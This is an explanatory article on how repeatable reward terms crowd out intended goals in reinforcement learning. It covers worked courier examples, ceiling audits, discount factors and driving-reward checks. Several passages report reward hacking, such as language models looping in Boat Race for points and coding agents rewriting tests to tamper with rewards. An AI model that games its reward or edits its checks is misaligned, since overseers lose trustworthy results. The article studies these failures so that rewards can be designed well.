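# How a reward term that can be collected without end crowds out the intended objective in AI training

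## Why a repeatable reward can outweigh a goal that pays once

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule gives it a number after each action, and training makes the actions that lead to a higher total more likely. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a system this way on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that these points would reflect the goal of finishing. The trained boat instead found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after being knocked over, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each target just as it came back. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat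 caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Without finishing the race, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat can score by completing the course in the normal way.

Crowding out, as this report uses the term, can happen in any task where the designer adds several rewards together. If the system can collect one reward repeatedly, while the reward for the goal comes only once or levels off, the system may get the highest total by collecting the repeatable reward and ignoring the goal.

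### Rewards, returns and proxies

The reward is the number that the system (often called the agent) receives at one step. Designers usually build it from parts, such as a payment for each target hit and a deduction for each collision, and each part is a reward term. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from a starting position to an ending such as a finish line or a crash. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many designers weight later rewards less, multiplying by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

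$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

When γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. A policy is the rule the system learns in training for choosing its actions, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Training on the return has an advantage over training on the next reward. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that provides wireless service to a crowd while its battery runs low. Staying above the crowd earns more reward now, but flying off to recharge earns more over the whole mission, so a policy trained on the return should learn to leave. The boat's behavior in the lagoon has the same cause, because a policy that gives distant rewards a lot of weight will also put a high value on a small reward that never stops.

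The intended objective is what the designer wants done. The CoastRunners score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in its place. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified when the proxy ranks outcomes in a different order than the intended objective would. Doubling every reward does no harm because the order stays the same, but a proxy that is nearly right everywhere will still produce circling if it ranks circling above finishing. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training language models on a small budget, Verma (2026) reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

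Designers often have little choice but to reward a proxy for their goal. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has an unambiguous goal, which is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. But agents succeed so rarely that a reward for this alone provides no useful training signal, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues explain in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monster after monster.

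Killing monsters is a repeatable term because the agent can collect it again without getting any further with the task. Such terms can be hard to spot. In two cases that Dharna and colleagues report, the repeatability came from the environment, so nobody could have found it by reading the reward formula alone. In the first, a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damage to enemy units, counted as lost hit points or shield points. One of the game's races has shields that regenerate, so its units can lose more points than they started with. The agents learned to hold off killing those units, let the shields recover and damage them again. In the second, a programmer training an agent on Pokémon Red rewarded it for each screen that looked new, to encourage exploration. The agent settled in the starting town beside animated water and flowers, which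 kept producing new-looking screens.

### A courier that does better by waiting

In an invented example, a courier starts at a waypoint with one parcel. Delivering it takes 50 steps of travel and one more for the handover, which earns a one-time reward of 100 and ends the episode. To encourage the courier to use waypoints, the designer adds a bonus, b, for every step it waits at one. The courier earns no bonus while travelling. For now, b = 1, rewards are not discounted, and the number of steps is unlimited.

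A courier that sets off at once collects 100 on step 51 and nothing afterwards, because the episode ends. A courier that stays at the waypoint has only 51 by then, but it reaches 100 after 100 steps and has more than the first courier from the next step on.

The designer also can't count on the courier to wait for a while and then deliver. A courier that waits n steps before setting off collects n + 100, so waiting one step longer always adds 1, and there is no best moment to leave. Waiting forever has an infinite return, which exceeds the finite return of every policy that delivers. Raising the delivery reward to 1,000 moves the crossing point from 100 steps to 1,000, but the same argument still applies.

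Waiting can outweigh delivery because delivery ends the episode. Delivery earns more per step, at almost 2 (100 over 51 steps) against 1 for waiting. Suppose that a handover instead put the courier straight back at the waypoint with a new parcel and no return journey. If training then maximised the average reward per step over the long run (an objective that Bista lists alongside the discounted return), the courier would deliver. Training on the return of a single episode compares a reward that ends the episode with one that can be collected again. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, makes the general point that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

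### Three properties that sound alike

Each waiting step gives the courier a reward of at most 1, but the total it can collect by waiting has no limit. So a designer can correctly call the reward bounded per step while someone else correctly calls it unbounded in total.

A reward term is bounded per step if the size of its value at any single step never exceeds some fixed number M. The waypoint bonus is bounded per step, with M = 1. A term is bounded per episode if its total over an episode never exceeds some fixed number, and the smallest such number is the term's ceiling. The delivery reward has a ceiling of 100. The waypoint bonus has no ceiling, because waiting for n steps earns b × n, which grows without limit when the number of steps is unlimited. Making the bonus smaller only delays the point at which waiting earns as much as delivery, to 10,000 steps with b = 0.01 and 100,000 steps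 with b = 0.001.

Mistaking a per-step bound on reward for a per-episode one can make a reward function worse. Designers of game-playing systems often clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to steady training. Clipping the courier's rewards this way cuts the delivery reward from 100 to 1 but leaves the waypoint bonus unchanged, so waiting for a single step earns as much as a delivery. A limit on the number of steps or a discount factor below 1 does turn a per-step bound into a per-episode one, but that bound may still be far above the reward for reaching the goal.

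A reward term saturates when each further reward shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a ceiling. If the first step of waiting gives a reward of 1, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2, however long the courier stays. A courier that never delivers then collects less than 2, while one that delivers collects at least 100. The courier still gains a little by waiting before it delivers, but the tenth step of waiting adds less than 0.002.

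Making the reward shrink with each step does not necessarily limit the total. If the nth step of waiting gives a reward of 1/√n, the reward per step falls towards zero, but the total grows without limit and passes 100 after about 2,570 steps. A plot of the reward per step would show only the decline, so the problem would be visible only in the running total.

A reward term can also have a ceiling without tapering off. For example, an agent might receive a reward of 30 only the first time it reaches a waypoint. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that a one-time milestone bonus like this avoids repeated accumulation but can still change which routes the agent prefers. The courier might make a detour to collect the 30, but staying at the waypoint would earn it nothing more.

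| Waypoint payment | Bounded per step | Bounded per episode | Saturates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every step of waiting | yes | no | no |
| 1/√n for the nth step | yes | no | no |
| 1, ½, ¼, … | yes | yes, total below 2 | yes |
| 30 once, on first arrival | yes | yes, total 30 | no, it stops at once |

### The same loop in a grid of eight squares

Boat Race, a test environment that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, simplifies CoastRunners to a ring of eight squares around a wall. Four of the squares have arrows pointing clockwise. Each step subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow adds 3. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts net progress around the track. An agent can step on and off a single arrow square from the correct side and collect the 3 each time while its hidden score stays at zero. *Traversing the solution space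 of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from well-behaved agents, which had to be trained on the hidden score because an agent trained on the visible reward alone finds the exploit by itself.

In Boat Race, the visible reward per step is the same for the exploit as for full laps. A full lap takes eight steps, earns 12 points and loses 8, for a gain of 4. Stepping on and off the same tile takes two steps, earns 3 points and loses 2, for a gain of 1. Both average half a point per step. This is a milder fault than the courier's, but agents still settle on the exploit, probably because a loop of two moves is easier to find by chance than a loop of eight.

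Language models do the same. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the environment into text, limited each episode to 50 steps and trained Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored near the minimum, with no gap of this kind between the visible and hidden scores. After training, the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models both reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, although the larger model's run stopped before it had fully settled. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps without any training on the task and got a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. At half a point per step, 50 steps can yield about 25, so the model that drove laps and the two that looped all came close to the maximum visible reward.

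Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to a failure of exploration, in which the models settle on the nearest reward and never try a full lap. This fits what they observed, and adding an incentive for varied behaviour did not help. But the tie between the lap and the loop suggests that more exploration could have only a limited effect, because a model that tried a full lap would earn no more reward than it already got from the loop.

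### No intention to cheat, and no bug

Dharna and colleagues argue that the NetHack agents were not cheating, because they had no information that camping was undesirable and simply maximised the feedback they got. The same reasoning applies to the circling boat. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, likewise place the fault in the task specification and not in the learning algorithm. The fault in the courier example also lies in the specification, since with b = 1, no discounting and no limit on steps, waiting forever is the correct answer to the problem as the designer wrote it. A courier that delivers promptly under these payments has not finished learning, perhaps because it has never tried waiting for more than 100 steps. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that better algorithms need more careful specifications, because a very good algorithm may find a solution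 that a poorer one would miss.

Language models complicate this slightly because they can describe what they are doing. In one Boat Race episode that Çağatan and Zhao reproduce, GPT-5-mini wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating between two squares, then kept doing it. But its prompt contained nothing about laps or what the rewards were for, so the remark is weak evidence that it intended to cheat.

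This failure is often grouped with two others. In reward tampering, the system interferes with the machinery that produces or records the reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value, and Wang and colleagues include coding agents that rewrite software tests. In the other, the system exploits a defect in the software around it, like the simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A courier would be tampering if it edited the delivery records, and exploiting a bug if it used a glitch that made the depot count a single parcel twice. The waiting courier does neither, so securing the records and fixing the glitch would not stop it from waiting at the waypoint.

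A faulty reward is harder to distinguish from a faulty environment than either is from tampering. In another of Dharna and colleagues' cases, StarCraft agents learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's own, fairly competent AI then took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary, so it counts as a flaw in the environment. Dharna and colleagues remark that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving. CoastRunners allows the same choice. Its designers could stop the targets from reappearing or reward each target only the first time a boat hits it, and either change would limit the total reward available in the lagoon.

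## Working out the most that each term can pay

A designer can catch the courier's waiting problem before training by calculating the largest total that each reward term could add to one episode. The designer first lists every term, including small bonuses and penalties added only to stabilize training. For each term, the designer records how much it adds each time it applies, how many times it can apply in one episode, whether it requires new progress on the task each time, and whether it continues to apply after the task is done. Multiplying the amount added each time by the maximum number of times gives the largest total.

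With the courier's episodes capped at 200 steps and the waypoint bonus still at 1, the table has two rows:

| Term | Reward per payment | Payments possible | Needs new progress | Continues after success | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 100 | 1 | yes | no | 100 |
| Waypoint bonus | 1 | 200 | no | no, delivery ends the episode | 200 |

The bonus can be collected 200 times without any progress, for a maximum total of twice the delivery reward. The number of times a term can be collected is the easiest figure to get wrong. In CoastRunners, a designer who assumed that a boat could hit each target only once would have calculated far too low a maximum. If nobody can show that a term stops giving reward, the safe estimate of its maximum is the largest reward it can give at any one step multiplied by the number of steps.

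The designer then lists a few degenerate behaviours, meaning ways of collecting reward without doing the job, and compares their returns with that of an intended run. Standing still, going in circles, ending the episode early and almost finishing are worth checking on nearly any task. Suppose the courier can end the episode early by abandoning the parcel on its first step, for no reward. The table also shows what happens if the designer replaces the waypoint bonus with a penalty for every step.

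| Behaviour | Bonus of 1 per waiting step | Cost of 1 per step | Cost of 3 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended run: deliver at once | 100 | 49 | −53 |
| Stand still at the waypoint | 200 | −200 | −600 |
| Circle: step away, step back, wait one step | 66 | −200 | −600 |
| End early: abandon the parcel | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Almost finish: walk to the door and stop | 0 | −200 | −600 |

With the bonus, standing still earns twice as much as delivering. Stopping at the door earns nothing here, but it belongs on the list because many designers reward closeness to a goal. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trains a legged robot to reach a target. It rewards closeness only during a final stretch of the episode and divides that reward by the length of the stretch, so the total cannot exceed 1, wherever the robot stands. The stretch also has to be long enough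 to make the robot stop at the target. If it is too short, the robot learns to lunge for the target just before time runs out, which would make a real robot crash.

### Bonuses for staying and costs for staying

A penalty of 1 per step makes immediate delivery the courier's best choice, but a penalty of 3 makes abandoning the parcel better. Abandoning it saves 50 steps and gives up a reward of 100, so the two choices are equally good at a penalty of 2 per step. So for a penalty, the designer needs to know both the most it can take away and how much of it the system can avoid by ending the episode early.

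Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding the same number to every reward is harmless only when all possible runs from a given state have the same length. The addition leaves the difference in reward between any two steps unchanged, but adding k to every step adds k times the length of the episode to the return. If the system can affect that length, a positive k favours long episodes and a negative k favours short ones.

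*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that imitate demonstrations or learn rewards, reduces this to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. The reward is +1 per step in one version, so the agent should keep moving back and forth, and −1 per step in the other, so it should end the episode at once. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long or short episodes will do well on one version and badly on the other.

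That bias can make a learning method look better than it is. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent earns reward for behaviour that a second network cannot tell apart from an expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that agents with always-positive rewards did not complete their tasks. With always-negative rewards, agents in the simpler environments completed the task even when the reward carried no information from the expert, because finishing stopped the losses. But when the task is to stay in a good state, such as upright, a per-step penalty gets in the way of learning to do so, according to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021).

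### A simulated walker that earns more by standing

Walking robots are a common case of this conflict, because the designer wants them both to stay up and to move. In *Humanoid*, a standard simulated task in the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, a two-legged figure is meant to walk forward as fast as it can without falling. It receives a "healthy" reward of 5 at every step while its torso stays between 1 and 2 metres high, plus 1.25 times its forward speed in metres per second. It loses 0.1 times the sum of its squared joint torques, and a further amount for hard contacts. An episode ends when the torso leaves the healthy range or after 1,000 steps, which is 15 seconds of simulated time.

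The healthy reward can therefore total at most 5,000 per episode. To earn as much from moving, the figure would have to average 4 metres per second, a fast run, for the whole episode. The torque penalty is tiny by comparison, at most 0.272 per step with 17 joints and a torque limit of 0.4 on each.

Under these numbers, a figure that walks without falling earns more than one that stands still, because it collects the healthy reward as well as the reward for moving forward. At 1 metre per second it earns 6.25 per time step before costs, or 6,250 in a full episode. But it has to stay up for 800 of the 1,000 time steps to match the 5,000 it would earn by standing still. A figure that is still learning to walk and falls after 300 time steps earns less than half as much as one that stands still for the whole episode. Training can therefore settle on standing still.

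Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) found in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that survival bonuses led their method to policies that stood still for a thousand steps, so they subtracted the bonus during training. They then found Humanoid policies with an average reward of over 11,500. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) also reports a humanoid that stands still, in a later version of the task, and subtracts the 5-point bonus. Both methods compare the total rewards of many variants of a policy, so if a variant takes a few steps and falls, its result immediately counts against walking.

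Removing the bonus does not always work. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker and found that it fell forward when the bonus was too small and stood still when it was too large. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) removed the bonus from three walking and hopping tasks and still trained agents to move, as long as a fall ended the episode. Without that rule, neither of the two algorithms it tested succeeded. A moving figure that falls under this rule loses all its future forward reward, so the rule can sometimes replace the bonus.

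Designers still use these bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move from human motion, gives a constant reward at each step to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. Without it, penalties could make falling over the highest-scoring option. The bonus has to outweigh the penalties in a normal run. The Humanoid bonus is more than 18 times the largest possible torque penalty, so there is room to make it smaller. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a one-legged figure, receives 1 per healthy step and 1 for each metre per second of forward speed. At 1 metre per second, it takes 500 steps to match the return for standing still for a full episode, compared with 800 for the Humanoid.

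Both environments also show why the entries should come from the running code as well as the formula. Before version 5, because of a bug, the figure received the healthy reward even on steps when it was unhealthy. Under the usual rule that a fall ends the episode, this added at most one extra reward per episode. In version 4 of Humanoid, another bug kept the contact cost at zero, so that term had no effect even though it appeared in the formula.

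### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Comparing a few simple behaviours has also exposed faults in published research. In Knox's lecture example, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 for crashing, for a total of 3. A car that stays parked earns 0, which is less than the car that crashes.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for published rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. Nine gave enough information to compare the returns of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and a car that never leaves its parking space. The car that crashed had the higher return under seven of the nine rewards.

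Four of the nine show how the totals arise. CARLA is an open driving simulator, and CIRL is a method for training cars in it. In *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (2020), the learned policy chooses manoeuvres and a separate planner carries them out. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained cars to cross intersections where other traffic may be hidden from view.

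| Published reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Hierarchical planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

CARLA's reward gives 1 per metre of progress, and the crash in this calculation subtracts about 2, so it cancels only about two metres of progress. CIRL's penalty for hitting a vehicle is 100, but every tenth of a second the car receives a reward equal to its speed in km/h, so at 60 km/h it recovers the penalty in less than a fifth of a second. In the hierarchical planner, a parked car loses reward every second for missing its desired speed, until a six-minute limit runs out. As with the courier's abandoned parcel, the per-step penalty makes failing early better than sitting still.

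The comparison of crashing with parking is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Another asks how much risk a reward tolerates. If a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

For the reward used by Isele and colleagues, p is about 0.83, so driving scores higher than parking on average even if one trip in seven ends in a crash. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would still score higher than parking for a car with 2,000 times the paper's rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

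The remaining checks look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of its outcome, loopholes that show up in trained behaviour, and outcomes that the reward leaves out. Three more checks, which only give warnings, cover terms that count the same outcome twice, rewards tuned by trial and error, and papers that do not fully describe the task. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function clearly rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Rewarding a car for staying near the centre can discourage it from moving over to avoid a pedestrian.

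The returns depend on assumptions about route length and speed, and the calculations ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used. One of the seven reward functions that gave the crash a higher return came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But most of the gaps are far too large for a small change in the assumptions to close. A stronger objection is that a heavy crash penalty can teach a policy early in training never to drive. Knox and colleagues accept this risk and suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper size as the policy improves.

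### What experts do instead of adding up

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched it, adjusted the reward and tried again. This may be why the survey found no blatant loops like the boat's, since a designer who saw one would fix it.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and chose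 a learning algorithm and its settings. Every algorithm on offer could learn the task from just a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97 percent of participants added rewards or penalties for other things.

When food and water were far apart, 53 percent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the intended task. The main cause was that people ranked situations instead of adding up rewards. During the session, 83 percent described giving better situations higher numbers. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for the reverse and −1 for being both. The ranking is sensible, but under these rewards the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, without ever eating. Drinking earns 0.3 a step, up to 60 over the episode. A ceiling table would have shown that the agent could collect this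 reward 200 times without getting any closer to food.

Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and noticing it did not always help. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The same person submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that situation.

Designing rewards by trial and error also fitted them to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least when food and water were close together. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), at least one discarded reward did much better than the final choice under at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward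 that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm in favor of one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

In a separate experiment without participants, the researchers ranked 107 rewards by how well four algorithms learned from them. A reward's rank under one algorithm was a poor predictor of its rank under another, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings. All these results come from one small grid world, and many of the participants were students, so the percentages may not carry over to professional teams. But the arithmetic mistake does not depend on the grid or the algorithm, and a designer can check for it without training an agent.

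### Behaviours that nobody thought to list

The list of degenerate behaviours is the weak part of the audit, because nobody can list every way to misuse a reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to Knox and colleagues' checks. It argues that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical for a task as complex as driving, and suggests generating difficult traffic scenarios automatically as a first step towards a better test.

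Even in the courier example, none of the four behaviours in the table resembles the one with the highest return. If the courier waits for 149 steps before setting off, it hands over the parcel on step 200 and collects 149 + 100 = 249, which is more than it would get by standing still.

Ceilings help here because they apply to every behaviour, including those nobody has imagined. Let C be the sum of the ceilings of all the terms that can pay without the task being finished. A run that never finishes can return at most C. If

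$$C < G_{\text{intended}}$$

then no such run can beat the intended one, whatever the system does. The courier fails this test, since C is 200 and the intended run returns 100. With a bonus of 0.4 per step, C falls to 80 and the courier passes, so abandoning the delivery can never be its best choice. It can still gain by delaying, because waiting 149 steps before delivering would return 159.6. The test rules out giving up on the task, but not dawdling over it.

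A reward can fail the test without being faulty. The system may be unable to reach all the ceilings in the same episode, and the intended run may collect some of the same rewards, as the walking humanoid does. A high ceiling is a reason for the designer to examine that term. In the hierarchical planner, the car receives up to 7.5 per second for keeping its distance from other vehicles, or 2,700 over the six-minute limit, but only 100 for arriving. The learned policy also sets the car's desired speed. If the road is empty, as Knox and colleagues assume, a car that set its desired speed almost to zero until time ran out would collect over 2,200, about four times the total return of a trip that arrives. This result follows from the formula alone, and a minimum speed elsewhere in the software would prevent it. Comparing a crash with a parked car would not have revealed this possibility.

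The test is reliable only if no term can exceed the maximum entered for it. In the StarCraft case, a designer might have calculated the maximum damage reward from the enemy units' starting health and shields, which would have been too low because shields regenerate. Multiplying the most damage possible in one step by the number of steps gives a much higher maximum, but it holds whether or not the shields regenerate. If that maximum is too high to pass the test, the designer has to find a lower limit that the reward can't exceed or change the term. Logging each term's total during training can show whether the limit holds.

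## Choosing the discount factor

A discount factor below 1 gives the courier's waypoint bonus a ceiling even when the number of steps is unlimited. A courier that waits forever collects

$$W = b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \cdots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

A courier that sets off at once collects its 100 after 50 steps of delay, so its return is

$$D = 100\,\gamma^{50}$$

With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, waiting returns 100 and delivering returns 60.5. Lowering γ reduces the total value of the endless bonuses, but it also reduces the value of the delivery, which is 50 steps away.

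| γ | Deliver at once | Wait forever, b = 0.5 | Wait forever, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 7.7 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.98 | 36.4 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 60.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 77.8 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 95.1 | 500 | 1,000 |

With b = 1, waiting is worth more than delivery in every row. With b = 0.5, delivery is worth more only at γ = 0.98 and 0.99. At γ = 0.9, fifty steps of discounting remove more than 99 percent of the delivery's value. As γ approaches 1, the value of waiting grows without limit, while delivery can never be worth more than 100.

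### The range that works

Delivery beats waiting when D is greater than W, which is the same as

$$100\,\gamma^{50}(1-\gamma) > b$$

The left-hand side is 0 at γ = 0 and again at γ = 1. It peaks in between, at γ = 50/51 or about 0.980, where it equals about 0.73. If the bonus is larger than that, no discount factor makes the courier deliver. For a goal that pays G after T steps of delay, the peak is at γ = T/(T + 1), and the bonus has to stay below

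$$b_{\max} = \frac{G}{T+1}\left(\frac{T}{T+1}\right)^{T} \approx \frac{G}{e\,(T+1)}$$

where e is about 2.718. The approximation gives 0.72 for the courier, slightly below the exact figure.

Only the ratio of b to G matters here, so raising the delivery reward now helps, although it did not when rewards were undiscounted. A delivery worth 1,000 with a bonus of 1 works for the same discount factors as a delivery worth 100 with a bonus of 0.1. Doubling the travel time to 100 steps, however, halves the largest workable bonus, to 0.37. A courier can therefore succeed on nearby addresses and fail on distant ones. With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.98, it delivers parcels to addresses up to 68 steps away but never to those 69 or more steps away, so a designer who tested it only on nearby addresses would miss the failure.

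Designers often translate γ into an effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines it both as the number of steps that carry half of the total weight, ln 2 / ln(1/γ), and as 1/(1 − γ), which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon. For γ = 0.99, these are 69 and 100 steps. The quasi-horizon is convenient here because the value of waiting forever is exactly b times the quasi-horizon. At the courier's best discount factor, the quasi-horizon is 51 steps, the length of a delivery.

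| Bonus b | Delivery wins for γ between about | Quasi-horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.866 and 0.9999 | 7 to 9,950 |
| 0.1 | 0.915 and 0.9989 | 12 to 949 |
| 0.25 | 0.938 and 0.997 | 16 to 346 |
| 0.5 | 0.959 and 0.993 | 24 to 140 |
| 0.7 | 0.974 and 0.985 | 39 to 68 |
| 0.73 or more | no value | none |

The discount factor γ sets a horizon in steps, so the horizon's length in seconds depends on how long each step lasts. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) mentions a system with γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds. In that system, a reward one second away is 200 steps away and keeps only about 13 percent of its value. Doubling a controller's step rate without changing γ halves its horizon in seconds.

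Designers have reasons to keep discounting. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent that earns 1 for reaching a goal has no reason to hurry unless delay reduces its return. The same thesis notes that training with neural networks is generally more stable with γ below 1, even when the real objective is undiscounted. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) measured the effect of γ on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, but the standard algorithm they used performed best at γ of about 0.99, a quasi-horizon of 100 steps, and worse at higher values.

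For long tasks the two requirements conflict. If a delivery took 500 steps of travel, the best discount factor for the courier would be about 0.998, and the largest safe bonus would be 0.073. If the algorithm trains reliably only up to 0.99, the largest safe bonus falls to 0.0066. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) describes the general limit that discounting restricts an agent to time scales of roughly a multiple of the half-life. For tasks beyond that limit, changing the bonus is easier than searching for a better γ.

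### When the loop costs something

The upper limit on γ exists because each step in the loop earns a positive reward. If each step earns a negative reward instead, the total return from looping forever falls as γ approaches 1, and γ has only a lower limit.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0 and the goal is at 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, so walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The agent can also push against the wall at position 0, which costs 1 each time and doesn't move it. With a discount factor γ, pushing forever costs 1/(1 − γ), which is less than the discounted cost of the walk for any γ below about 0.916. The agent then stays at the wall even though the goal is reachable and the undiscounted cost of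 staying is infinite.

Tessler and Mannor built a grid with a similar trap. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and each step in a puddle gives −0.5. The best route to the goal gives a total reward of −6.5. With a discount factor below about 0.7, the agent settles in the puddle and ends with −11.

In both examples a higher γ solves the problem. Tessler and Mannor cite a general result behind this by the statistician David Blackwell. In episodes of limited length, every discount factor above some critical value leads to a policy that also maximises the undiscounted total. This helps only if the undiscounted total favours the right behaviour. The courier's undiscounted total does not, so a γ close to 1 leads to the same wrong behaviour.

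Another option is to change what the discount counts. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) studies tasks in which an agent must keep returning to certain states, and finds that no constant discount per time step avoids what it calls "catastrophic myopic behavior". Its method applies the discount once per visit, however long the agent takes between visits. If the courier's discount likewise applied only on steps that gave a reward, delivery would be worth the full 100 however long the journey took. Waiting with b = 1 would then be worth less than delivering for any γ below 0.99. However, the courier would have no reason to take a short route.

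### Why a little longer becomes never

Someone might expect a courier that slightly prefers waiting to wait slightly too long. It doesn't. If it waits n steps and then sets off, it collects n bonuses and a delivery that is n steps later, and the return works out as

$$W + \gamma^{n}(D - W)$$

As n grows, γⁿ falls from 1 towards 0, and the return moves steadily from D to W. The courier therefore does best to leave at once if D is larger, and never to leave if W is larger, because each extra step of waiting then improves the return. With b = 0.5, raising γ from 0.992 to 0.994 changes the best policy from delivering immediately to never delivering.

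After waiting one step, the courier is still at the waypoint with the same parcel and the same future rewards available, so if waiting was worthwhile once, it is worthwhile again. A deadline would break this pattern, because each step of waiting would use up some of the remaining time.

An agent can postpone acting forever even without a bonus for waiting. In Hutter's example, an agent can act only once but chooses when, and if it acts in cycle k it receives (k − 1)/k. The reward is 0 in the first cycle, ½ in the second and ⅔ in the third, and it approaches 1. An agent with a lifetime of m cycles should act in the last one, so a longer lifetime means a longer delay. An agent that lives forever never acts and receives nothing, although it could have received almost 1. Hutter sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that always plans two cycles ahead also never acts, because acting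 in the next cycle always yields more reward than acting now.

Discounting does solve this case. Waiting from cycle k to cycle k + 1 adds only 1/(k(k + 1)) to the reward, which soon becomes less than the discount removes. With γ = 0.99 the agent acts in cycle 10 or 11, which are equally good, and with γ = 0.9999 it acts around cycle 100. The courier is a harder case because its hundredth step of waiting earns as much reward as its first.

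### Average reward and a goal that pays once

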